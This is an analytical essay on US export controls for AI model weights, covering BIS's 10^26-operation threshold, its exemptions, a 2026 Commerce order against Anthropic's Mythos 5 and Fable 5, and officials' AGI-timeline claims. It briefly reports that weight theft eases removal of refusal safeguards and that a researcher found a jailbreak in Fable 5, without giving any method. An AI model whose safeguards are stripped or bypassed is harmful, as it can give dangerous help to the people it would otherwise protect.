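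Weights are also far easier to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. BIS pointed out that a thief could copy the weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly, and that a terrorist group might keep the model's full abilities permanently. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but BIS wrote that these safeguards are easier to remove with direct access to the weights.

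Since BIS was worried about theft, it imposed no new restrictions on people who use a model over the internet. A customer in Brazil could keep sending questions to an American chatbot. The American company needed a license only to put the weights on a server in Brazil, and it was often exempt from that requirement too. Developers based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could use a license exception to store weights anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries, provided they met security standards. BIS set a presumption of denial for other exports outside the allied group.

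BIS also claimed authority over some foreign models. If a company in India trained a model above the threshold in a data center with controlled chips, the weights would be subject to US rules, because BIS treated the chips as a major component of the plant that produced the weights.

### How BIS counted operations

BIS counted the operations used in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning. It left out the work of collecting and preparing data. As an example it used a single layer of a neural network with N weights, trained on D pieces of data. Running the layer on one piece of data takes N multiply-accumulates, or 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. The total is:

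operations = 6 × N × D

If this formula roughly holds for a whole language model, training one with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion pieces of text takes 10^26 operations.

BIS added a rule for synthetic data because a developer could otherwise use a large model's output to train a small one that fell below the threshold. For example, a company might use 10^26 operations to train a closed model, then use that model to generate half the training text for a second model that takes only 10^24. If the company kept that text private, BIS would add the first model's operations to the second model's total, and the second model would need a license too. The rule applied when more than 10% of the training operations used such text from a single model.

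### The two exemptions

BIS exempted all open weights, meaning weights that a developer has published. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that "for now" the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It cited benefits such as safety research by small independent groups and translation tools built by small companies. People could fine-tune an open model without losing the exemption, up to a limit. BIS gave this limit as 2 × 10^25 operations in the preamble but 2.5 × 10^25 in the entry, or a quarter of the training operations if that was higher.

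The second exemption was meant for closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model's weights when a better model was free to download. But the exemption doesn't quite achieve this, because it compares training operations instead of abilities. It covers a closed model if developers trained it with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model.

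The exemption for closed models trained with less compute than the best open model would have worked badly if good open models took little compute to train. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model and reported training it with about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. That is about 116,000 chip-days, or roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. If V3 had been the best open model, the exemption would have covered only closed models trained with less than about 4 × 10^24 operations, which were already far below the 10^26 threshold. A closed model trained with 10^26 operations would have needed a license even if it was worse than V3.

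### What 10^26 operations means in chips

An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed:

989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.42 × 10^19 operations per chip per day

10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could train a model at the threshold in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s, or about 39,000 if the chips ran at 30% of peak speed.

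Under the chip limits in the same rule, an authorized company in a middle-group country could have had about 40,000 H100s there in early 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. The first cluster could do 10^26 operations in about 73 days, and the second in about nine. BIS scheduled this eightfold increase in the chip limits but no increase in the weight threshold, which could rise only if open models improved enough to trigger the second exemption.

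### Where the number came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to report to the government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of safety tests. It let Commerce change the number later, and it set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

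In the diffusion rule, BIS cited the order for its definition of model weights. It argued that controlling the weights of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would be ineffective, because companies around the world already stored them and foreign developers offered similar models. BIS thought it could still contain models above that threshold.

Setting the number wrongly mattered more once it was also used for licenses, because a developer that crossed it could lose the right to put its model on a server abroad, rather than just having to fill in forms. On January 20, 2025, five days after BIS published the diffusion rule, President Trump revoked the order the number came from, but the number remained in the export regulations.

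Developers soon passed 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times that number. The leading American companies rarely publish their totals, so a complete list for 2026 isn't possible. But BIS wrote that developers were scaling up their largest models severalfold each year, and at that rate the flagship models of 2026 very probably passed the threshold too.

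### What BIS expected these models to do

BIS repeated its December 2024 warnings about military and intelligence uses, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, and AI helping non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that malicious actors might use model weights to get step-by-step instructions for chemical or biological weapons, or to build AI agents that carry out advanced cyberattacks.

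None of these harms requires AGI. A model that excels only at chemistry could help someone make a nerve agent. Surveillance is the weakest of the four reasons for a 10^26 threshold, because police forces can recognize faces and voices with models trained with a tiny fraction of that computing.

BIS also wrote that existing models had shown "concerning capabilities", and that technical experts across the government agreed the next generation, trained on 10^26 operations, "will significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. BIS counted a generation as about 12 months in its chip limits, so the experts seem to have expected the change within a year or so, a shorter horizon than in any earlier preamble.

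The weight control made sense only if BIS expected the next generation of models to be more dangerous than the last. BIS considered a control on existing models pointless, so without that forecast it would have had almost nothing to control.

BIS claimed only that AI would significantly lower the barriers to untrained people making biological weapons, and it didn't say that this would change the military balance. Its claim is a forecast of the third type, continuing progress, with an unusually near horizon. An official could reply that AI which lets untrained people make these weapons would be transformative whatever else it could do, but BIS's claim was weaker than that.

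BIS wrote that staged diffusion would allow "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation" and time to develop safety measures before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world. This is also a reason for the one-year gap in the chip limits, though officials did not give it in the remarks reported from the launch call.

### Is training compute a good stand-in for danger?

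BIS called the amount of computation used in training a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and said it was generally agreed that performance rises with computation "given a fixed model architecture". This condition weakens the proxy, since developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. In the same preamble, BIS acknowledged that proprietary advances had let closed developers get more capability out of the same amount of computation.

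A model trained with far less computation can outperform one trained with more. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024. DeepSeek used about a tenth of that for V3, its open model from the same year, and reported better overall benchmark results. Similarly, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier in 2025, although GPT-5 was the stronger model.

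The threshold also fit badly with one of BIS's own examples, a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help non-experts make weapons. Such specialized models usually take far less than 10^26 operations to train, which is presumably why the executive order had a separate limit for models trained on biological data. BIS didn't include one in 4E091.

Before the rule, Sara Hooker, a researcher then at the AI company Cohere, had argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler were more favorable in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They saw computation as the best available first filter for deciding which models need a closer look, but argued that it shouldn't determine by itself what developers must do about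 the risks. BIS used it as more than a first filter, because a model above the threshold faced a license requirement without any examination of its abilities, unless the second exemption applied.

Still, BIS had a good practical reason to use a compute threshold. Developers set a computing budget before training, so they would know in advance whether they needed a license. They can measure a model's skill at chemistry or hacking only once it exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try.

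BIS promised to "consider alternative approaches as they become available". The rule had received 67 public comments by mid-May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), but BIS never revised the threshold.

### The letter to Anthropic

BIS never enforced the weight control because the Trump administration announced two days before the May 2025 compliance date that it would drop the whole rule. In guidance issued at the same time, BIS warned that a foreign company training a model for Chinese firms could be placed on the Entity List if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning included no compute threshold.

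Thirteen months later, the government restricted two American models directly. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, three days earlier. The company said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

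News agencies that saw the letter described its reasons differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick cited laws but gave no other basis for the restrictions. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says he noted a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he relied partly on a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. Both news reports may describe the same passage, in which Lutnick may have repeated this legal test without saying why these models met it.

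He also relied on the part of section 1758 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Agencies must first identify the technology through public comment, which raises doubts about a letter written three days after Fable 5's release. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

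Unofficial explanations centered on a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to the problem. Reuters reports that the government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

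All these explanations concern what the models could already do or how the company had behaved. The reported text of the letter contains no forecast, and its stated concern about military intelligence is about what the models could already do.

| | Entry 4E091 (January 2025) | Letter to Anthropic (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Mythos and Fable, by name |
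| What needed a license | Sending the weights abroad | Giving foreign nationals access to the models |
| Foreign employees of US developers | No license needed | License needed at first |
| Danger cited | What the next generation would enable | Diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| Period of effect | Never enforced | 18 days |

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, Commerce lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a national security review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

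The episode gives some support to BIS's January 2025 forecast. Within about 18 months, officials and Anthropic were both treating a model's hacking ability as a danger, and Anthropic had held Mythos back from wide release for that reason. The episode gives less support to the design of BIS's control. Officials were alarmed by particular abilities and a faulty safeguard, and the main concern was remote users, whom BIS had deliberately left unrestricted in 4E091. Reuters reports that export control experts doubted whether the regulations cover remote access at all.

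### The end of the weight control

BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026, when it formally rescinded the diffusion rule as part of new controls on remote access to chips. In its press release, BIS discussed chips and servers and gave no reason for dropping the control on weights. The deletion didn't affect the two provisions that Lutnick had cited in June, so Commerce could still try to restrict a named model by letter.

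## What do Biden officials now say they expected from AI?

Several White House officials who worked on the October 2022 chip rule now say that AI mattered more to them than BIS's preamble suggested. They remember believing that computing power would decide which country led in AI, and some remember expecting AI to improve very quickly. But none claims that, when BIS issued the rule, they expected AGI by a particular year. They gave forecasts with dates only in 2025, after leaving office.

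### Compute, scaling and AGI

Officials who say that AI was important to them can mean different things. An official may not expect AI to become very powerful but still believe that computing power (compute) decides which country leads in it. The country with the most compute would have the best AI, even if the best AI were only good at translation and recognizing faces. Someone who believes in continued scaling also expects models to keep improving for years as developers train them with more compute. An official who predicts AGI by a certain year must also believe that human-level ability is close enough for these improvements to reach it by then.

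Much of the belief in compute goes back to the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With a well-chosen model size, the loss fell roughly like this:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). An official could reasonably infer that a country with ten times the compute would have better models. But the scaling law doesn't include time or give the loss at which a model would match a person, so predicting AGI by 2028 from it also requires guessing how fast developers will add compute and what abilities a lower loss will bring.

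### What the 2022 team remembers

Ben Buchanan, later the White House special adviser on AI, said he became convinced of the importance of compute between 2018 and 2020. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he said that the scaling laws, followed in May 2020 by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had persuaded him and others who were about to join the administration. In 2021, he and a small group of colleagues began arguing for export controls inside the White House. He said his views about compute and national security were then hypotheses he couldn't prove to anyone.

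The host, Jordan Schneider, asked whether the CHIPS Act, with its factory subsidies, had been an AGI policy. Buchanan said it was a supply chain policy that people could support without believing even in very powerful AI, and "not an AGI-focused policy at all". He then turned to the export controls, which he said "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies." He said officials had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and other uses of the chips, and that everything in that justification was "completely true".

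This claim is about whether the controls were wise without a forecast. It doesn't settle whether a forecast was among Buchanan's reasons for wanting them. He called the controls a good action "given the importance of computing power", so his case for them depended on a belief about AI, though not on a date.

Chris McGuire was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. In 2026 he said on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that the administration's theory in 2021 and 2022 was that the scaling laws would hold. If they did, AI that seemed only passable might soon be extremely good. He said a model that could think as well as people, even at niche tasks, would be extraordinarily valuable for national security. He didn't say when he had expected such a model.

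McGuire also said that his colleagues differed in how confident they were that scaling would continue. Some had no doubt, while he thought it a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee". He said that all of them thought the controls were worthwhile either way.

McGuire explained this last point only for the case in which AI chips turn out to matter a lot, but how far the policy rested on a forecast also depends on the other case. Suppose the controls cost the United States $10 billion, and are worth $100 billion if scaling continues but $5 billion if it doesn't. They are then worthwhile on average if the chance of continued scaling is above about 5%. An official with modest confidence in continued scaling would support them, but that support would still depend on the forecast. The policy would be worthwhile "no matter what", as McGuire put it, only if the benefit without scaling were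 also above $10 billion.

He also said that the controls would hurt more each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a leading model grows fourfold a year, while a Chinese developer under export controls can only double its own. After one year the developer is six months behind. After four years it has 16 times its original compute, a level the leaders reached after two years, so it is two years behind. If the leaders' compute then stopped growing, the developer would catch up in another four years.

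This argument depends on continued scaling but doesn't require AGI to be near. It also explains why McGuire said DeepSeek's success in early 2025 hadn't surprised him, because he expected the controls to have little effect at first. The podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, put the American lead in 2026 at only three to six months. McGuire acknowledged loopholes such as smuggling, and said Chinese companies could legally train models on American cloud services.

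Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy at the National Security Council, gave the account that differs most from BIS's preamble. He was head of national security policy at Anthropic when he recorded ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* in September 2025. He said language model development had been "a big focus" in 2022, but the easiest thing for people to understand was that the chips were used in computers for nuclear modeling and weapons design. That reason was true, he said, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls". He seems to have meant that weapons laboratories need too few chips for the controls to hold them back much.

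If Chhabra is right, officials emphasized a military reason partly because listeners would understand it. The chip thresholds support his account because they fit hardware for training AI far better than hardware for simulating nuclear explosions. But he didn't say who chose the nuclear example, or whether the people who drafted the rule at BIS shared his view. Earlier in the interview, Schneider asked how much a small probability of extreme AI scenarios had influenced policy. Chhabra answered by describing what AI could already do in coding and hacking, so the interview doesn't show whether officials discussed AGI in 2022.

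### How near they thought AGI was

Jake Sullivan, national security advisor throughout the Biden administration, gave his clearest account of his thinking in 2022 in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). Asked about his call for "as large of a lead as possible", he said that even before ChatGPT "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything", and that compute was central to an advantage in AI. This would explain why he no longer thought a lead of two generations was enough, which he didn't make clear in his 2022 speech. He didn't mention AGI or say how soon he had expected the transformation.

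Sullivan was more specific about timing in an August 2025 podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He called transformative AI within a couple of years "a distinct possibility" and said he had taken that possibility very seriously in office. But he didn't think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed. He had called technologists about *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Some found it credible, while others were more doubtful.

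Sullivan has said that he took fast AI seriously in office, but not when in those four years he started to, though he said that demonstrations of language models impressed him early in the job. In October 2024 he described expert opinion about AI's pace as divided, and in January 2025 he told reporters about developers' forecasts of superhuman AI. Two days before he left office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. So the evidence that he took a short timeline seriously is good for his last months in office and weak for 2022.

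Buchanan gave his best-known forecast to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025. Klein opened the interview by saying that many insiders now expected AGI within two to three years. Buchanan said he wasn't sure AGI itself would arrive in the next four years or so, but he expected something like it. He said the Biden administration had been building a foundation for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office". He called the chip controls a good step officials could take early to buy time.

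The Times headlined the interview "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", which is stronger than what Buchanan said. He was describing his own expectation in 2025, and his remark about a foundation doesn't show that he already expected AGI by 2029 when he argued for the controls in 2021.

Chhabra said on ChinaTalk that transformative capabilities would probably arrive over the next three years. He called this "our perspective", meaning Anthropic's, and said people should discount it "in a healthy way". He added that even a 60% or 70% chance would have large consequences for grand strategy.

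| Speaker | Compute decides who leads | Scaling will continue | AGI or transformative AI by a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Yes, since 2018–2020 | Yes, though he couldn't prove it in 2021 | Something like AGI within about four years (said in March 2025) |
| McGuire | Yes, in 2021–2022 | A strong possibility in 2021–2022 | No date given |
| Chhabra | Implied for 2022 | Implied for 2022 | Transformative capabilities within three years (said in September 2025) |
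| Sullivan | Yes, before ChatGPT | Implied by his "conviction" before ChatGPT | Possible within a couple of years, not certain by 2030 (said in August 2025) |

Sullivan has since treated the speed of AI progress as an open question for strategists. His *Foreign Affairs* essay with Tal Feldman describes eight possible worlds based on three uncertainties: whether AI reaches superintelligence or improves unevenly up to some limit, whether rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the most advanced AI. In a November 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he worried that governments and companies were making strategy with "a lot of hidden assumptions". He said they don't work out how confident they are in fast progress towards AGI compared with a slower path, although the right policy differs between the two. He was talking about current strategy, but if officials had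 agreed on an AI timeline in 2022, it would be strange for him to make this complaint without mentioning it.

### What they wrote and said before ChatGPT

The strongest confirmation of these accounts comes from what Buchanan wrote in 2020, before ChatGPT and before he joined the government. In August, he published a paper on the "AI triad" for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It summarized modern AI as machine learning systems that use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data. Policymakers could then ask which of the three ingredients they could influence. That summer he also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington paid too much attention to data and too little to compute.

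Buchanan was more cautious in the triad paper than when he later described compute as the "fulcrum". He wrote that all three ingredients were vital and that their relative priority changed as the technology developed. The paper offered a framework for thinking about AI policy and didn't forecast AGI by a certain year.

Saif Khan, whom Buchanan names as one of the group that pushed for the controls, and Alexander Mann argued in April 2020 that developers needed the most advanced AI chips to build advanced AI at a reasonable cost. They pointed out that the United States and a few allied democracies dominated the supply chain, which created an opportunity for export controls. Their argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and it is close to the policy BIS adopted two and a half years later.

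Sullivan's 2022 record supports him less well. In his September speech, he listed AI with quantum systems, biotechnology and clean energy, and didn't single out compute as the key to AI. The speech doesn't suggest that he expected AI in particular to transform basically everything, though he may have been more convinced than he let on, since he was also trying to win support for spending on several industries.

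Officials at BIS described the October 2022 rule differently from the White House group. Estevez, who ran the agency, talked that month about missiles and radar. Kendler said the controls depended on the chips' technical parameters, but also called AI an advantage in any field, which is close to Sullivan's later account. None of the four men in the table worked at BIS, so their interviews are better evidence of why the White House wanted the rule than of what its drafters believed. Buchanan said the rule went through a long interagency process, and some of the officials who approved it may have found the military reason sufficient.

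### Where the accounts conflict

Buchanan and Chhabra agree that the military reason was true, but disagree about how much it could justify. Buchanan presents it as enough to make the controls wise without any assumption about AGI. If Chhabra is right that the controls would hardly affect nuclear modeling, then nuclear modeling can't justify cutting off every commercial buyer in China, though other military uses might. Chhabra argued that China's armed forces would get AI services from the country's cloud companies, which would make commercial data centers a military concern.

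Chhabra's argument about cloud companies also shows why the military and AI reasons for the controls can overlap. In the August 2025 podcast, host Nathan Labenz said that the public case for the controls seemed to have moved from denying China weapons, to denying it frontier models, to limiting how many AI workers it could run. Sullivan replied that some uses of the chips were "exquisite", as in a weapon system, and others more general, such as building powerful AI for military and intelligence advantage. He saw both as reasons not to supply a competitor. His answer is coherent, but it combines reasons that BIS gave separately. BIS named weapons and surveillance in 2022 and added frontier models only a year later.

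Sullivan's "we had conviction" is also hard to reconcile with McGuire's memory that officials were convinced to varying degrees. By "we," Sullivan may have loosely meant the advisers who brought him the idea. Buchanan said that Sullivan and the senior White House staff "heard us out" when most of the world was thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine, which suggests that the conviction began with more junior officials.

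The officials also disagreed about how far to go. Buchanan called his own view "always maximalist" and said he would have controlled high-bandwidth memory earlier and used the 2023 performance density test in 2022. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he had also weighed the risk of Chinese retaliation, the need to bring allies and companies along, and his wish to leave ordinary commercial technology alone. These concerns matter less to someone who is sure that decisive AI is two or three years away. Chhabra said that officials should take more risk if they think AI's capabilities could be transformative. The administration's restraint is some evidence that it hadn't settled on a short timeline, though a cautious official might fear retaliation under any timeline.

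In December 2024, less than three weeks after BIS tightened the equipment and memory controls, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand." She said CHIPS Act investment mattered more than export controls, and that the United States would win by out-innovating China. Someone who expected a short, decisive period in AI would probably have valued even a temporary delay. Raimondo may simply have been defending the program she was proudest of, but her remark makes it harder to attribute one view of AI to the whole administration.

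### Hindsight, employers and reputation

Between 2020 and 2025 developers kept getting better models by using more compute, so officials who had bet on this could say they had been right. Buchanan said that his hypotheses of 2021 now felt "validated". People who made a risky bet and won often remember having been surer than they were, and officials who doubted the scaling laws in 2021 have little reason to give interviews about it. McGuire's account is especially useful because he said he hadn't been certain, when he could have claimed that he was.

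Chhabra's job at Anthropic could affect his account. The company sells AI, supports export controls and had recently tightened its own ban on serving Chinese-owned companies, so it benefits if people believe that AI will soon be very powerful and that chips decide who leads. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also helped develop the 2020 scaling laws. Buchanan disclosed on ChinaTalk that he advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. Neither man's 2025 forecast is good evidence of what he thought in 2022, because by 2025 both had spent time with people who expect rapid progress.

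Buchanan's statement that the controls didn't need AGI, by contrast, plays down the role of forecasts. It also protects his reputation. If AGI arrives soon, he can say that he prepared for it, and if it doesn't, he can say that the policy never depended on it. His statement may still be true.

Sullivan gave his 2026 interviews while arguing against the Trump administration's decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, he described the original policy as a control on chips "for use for training of frontier AI models." That fits the thresholds BIS chose in 2022, but the reasons the agency gave that year didn't mention frontier models. The description also makes the H200 sales look like a direct reversal of the policy's purpose, as Sullivan argued.

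Interviewers often supplied the term AGI. Schneider introduced it when he asked Buchanan about the CHIPS Act, and Labenz asked Sullivan how "AGI pilled" he was. According to The Verge, Sullivan organized a Situation Room exercise in 2022 on an AI race between the United States and China, including "possibly even the arrival of AGI". This would be the best evidence that officials were already planning for AGI, but the phrase and the date are the reporter's, and the results are classified. Sullivan said only that the scenarios assumed the export controls would continue. If so, the exercise was probably held after October 2022, too late to have shaped the first rule.

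## What has Congress been told about AI timelines?

Two company executives told Congress in 2025 that AI able to match human experts was at most a few years away. Only one, a co-founder of Anthropic, also asked for stronger chip controls in the same statement. The officials who run the controls talked mostly about smuggling, fines and staffing. Other witnesses usually based their arguments on China's military plans or the need to stay ahead in technology. Members of Congress who discussed AGI gave no dates for it.

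### What officials asked for

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on June 12, 2025, that a bigger budget for his agency was a matter of national security in the global AI race, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The president had requested $303 million for the agency. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarizes hearings, put enforcement first among the topics discussed. Reuters reported a forecast by Kessler about Chinese chip production, not AI timelines. He estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, but warned against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly.

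Kessler returned to the full committee on July 14, 2026, for a hearing whose title included the words "the AI Arms Race". *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), his prepared statement, does not mention AI after the hearing's title. He reported that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and to add $20 million for the office that investigates imports for tariffs.

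Kessler's statement did not mention the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which Commerce had lifted two weeks earlier. He could have cited them as evidence that AI was quickly becoming dangerous and that BIS needed more staff to keep up.

Members asked Kessler about Nvidia's H200, a chip the administration had decided to let Chinese companies buy. He confirmed that some had bought it and said there had been "very few shipments", according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. A small number of chips would do little to give China more computing power than the United States, but if the danger is that a weapons laboratory will use them, who the buyers are matters more than how many chips were shipped.

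David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the stakes of his agency's mission had never been higher because adversaries were determined to get American dual-use technology (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026).

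These hearings were about budgets and enforcement, so talk of staff and fines is unsurprising. The White House budget office also reviews agency testimony in advance, which tends to remove speculation. The testimony is therefore weak evidence of what Kessler or Lutnick privately expected from AI, but it does show that officials asking for a 147% increase in enforcement money didn't think they needed an AI timeline to justify it.

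### Two dates from companies

At the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Winning the AI Race* on May 8, 2025, Altman (2025) recalled that a co-founder of OpenAI had told senators in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. He said the company was now confident it would reach AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. He called AGI a "weakly defined term" and used it for a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at a human level in many fields, which is a less demanding standard than matching people at almost every cognitive task.

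Altman said AGI was near, which is the clearest form of the fifth type of reason, but he didn't use this forecast to argue for chip controls, which he never mentioned in his written statement. He concluded from it instead that the United States should build more data centers and energy supply.

In *Winning the AI Race*, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compared AI to electricity, machine tools and digital computing, general-purpose technologies that took decades to spread through the economy (Smith, 2025). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that he wanted to keep the diffusion rule's safeguards against diversion to China but drop its caps on the middle group of countries. He said the caps had signaled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on American companies for AI. This is an argument about leadership, and it concerns customers that Microsoft would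 like to keep for a long time.

The strongest claim came on June 25, 2025, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He described "powerful AI" as something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said he believed it could be built by late 2026 or early 2027 (Clark 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*). His first recommendation was to maintain and strengthen the chip controls on China. In an addendum, he said the controls had already limited China's production of AI chips "during a critical window in AI development".

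Unlike the official on the January 2025 launch call, Clark said what would happen in this window and roughly when, so his testimony belongs to both the fourth and fifth types.

His date became less precise under questioning. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), he told one member that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026. He told another that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years", and a third that Congress should be ready in three or four years to discuss how such systems were changing society. These statements can all be true, because a system may be buildable before anyone builds it, and its effects may take longer. But they describe very different lengths of time, and a government laboratory couldn't test for "a country of geniuses".

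### How far behind was China?

A window argument also needs evidence that the United States is ahead. Anthropic had tested two versions of R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Clark reported that on some security-related tests each was about six months behind the leading American models when it was released. That matches the low end of the 6 to 18 months that the official on the launch call had estimated.

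The gap varied by task. In one test, Anthropic asked models to write code that would speed up the training of another model:

| System | Median speedup |
|---|---|
| Original R1 (January 2025) | 0.4% |
| Updated R1 (May 2025) | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 (October 2024) | 26.25% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 200% |
| Experienced human engineer | 400% |

The updated R1 did worse on this task than an Anthropic model seven months older, so China was more than six months behind on it. But the older model outperformed the updated R1 on only six of ten difficult hacking challenges. The updated R1 also beat Anthropic's latest models on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons.

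Anthropic wrote these tests, chose which results to give Congress and sells a competing product. Clark argued that such tests should stay private so that developers can't train their models to pass them. That is a good reason, but keeping them private also meant that members of Congress could not check the six-month estimate. Clark asked the government to run its own tests.

### The window argument in full

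Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the fullest version of this case in January 2025, in an essay called *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Investors were then asking whether DeepSeek's cheap models had made large numbers of chips unnecessary, and with them the controls. Amodei answered in several steps:

1. Developers improve models by using more compute and by finding more efficient methods. He put the gain from better methods at about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model from DeepSeek was roughly what the trend predicted.
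2. Companies would spend the savings on still better models. AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. China could get tens of thousands of chips by smuggling or through gaps in the rules, but not millions if the United States enforced its controls well.
4. The United States and its allies would then be the only ones with such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

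Officials left out the last step when they spoke of a critical window. Without that step, the efficiency gains in the first step work against the controls. Suppose the first such system takes 2 million chips to train in 2027. If methods improve fourfold a year, training the same system would take 500,000 chips in 2028, 125,000 in 2029 and about 31,000 in 2030. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips when Amodei wrote. The controls would give the United States about three years alone with that level of AI, or somewhat longer, since running many copies also takes chips.

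Three years could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research so much that a rival starting late can never catch up. If research instead slows as problems get harder, the controls will only have delayed that rival. Amodei said it was unclear whether the American advantage would last. The test results that Clark gave Congress five months later suggest that AI had begun to speed up AI research, but only to a limited extent, since Anthropic's best model was still only half as good as an experienced engineer at speeding up training.

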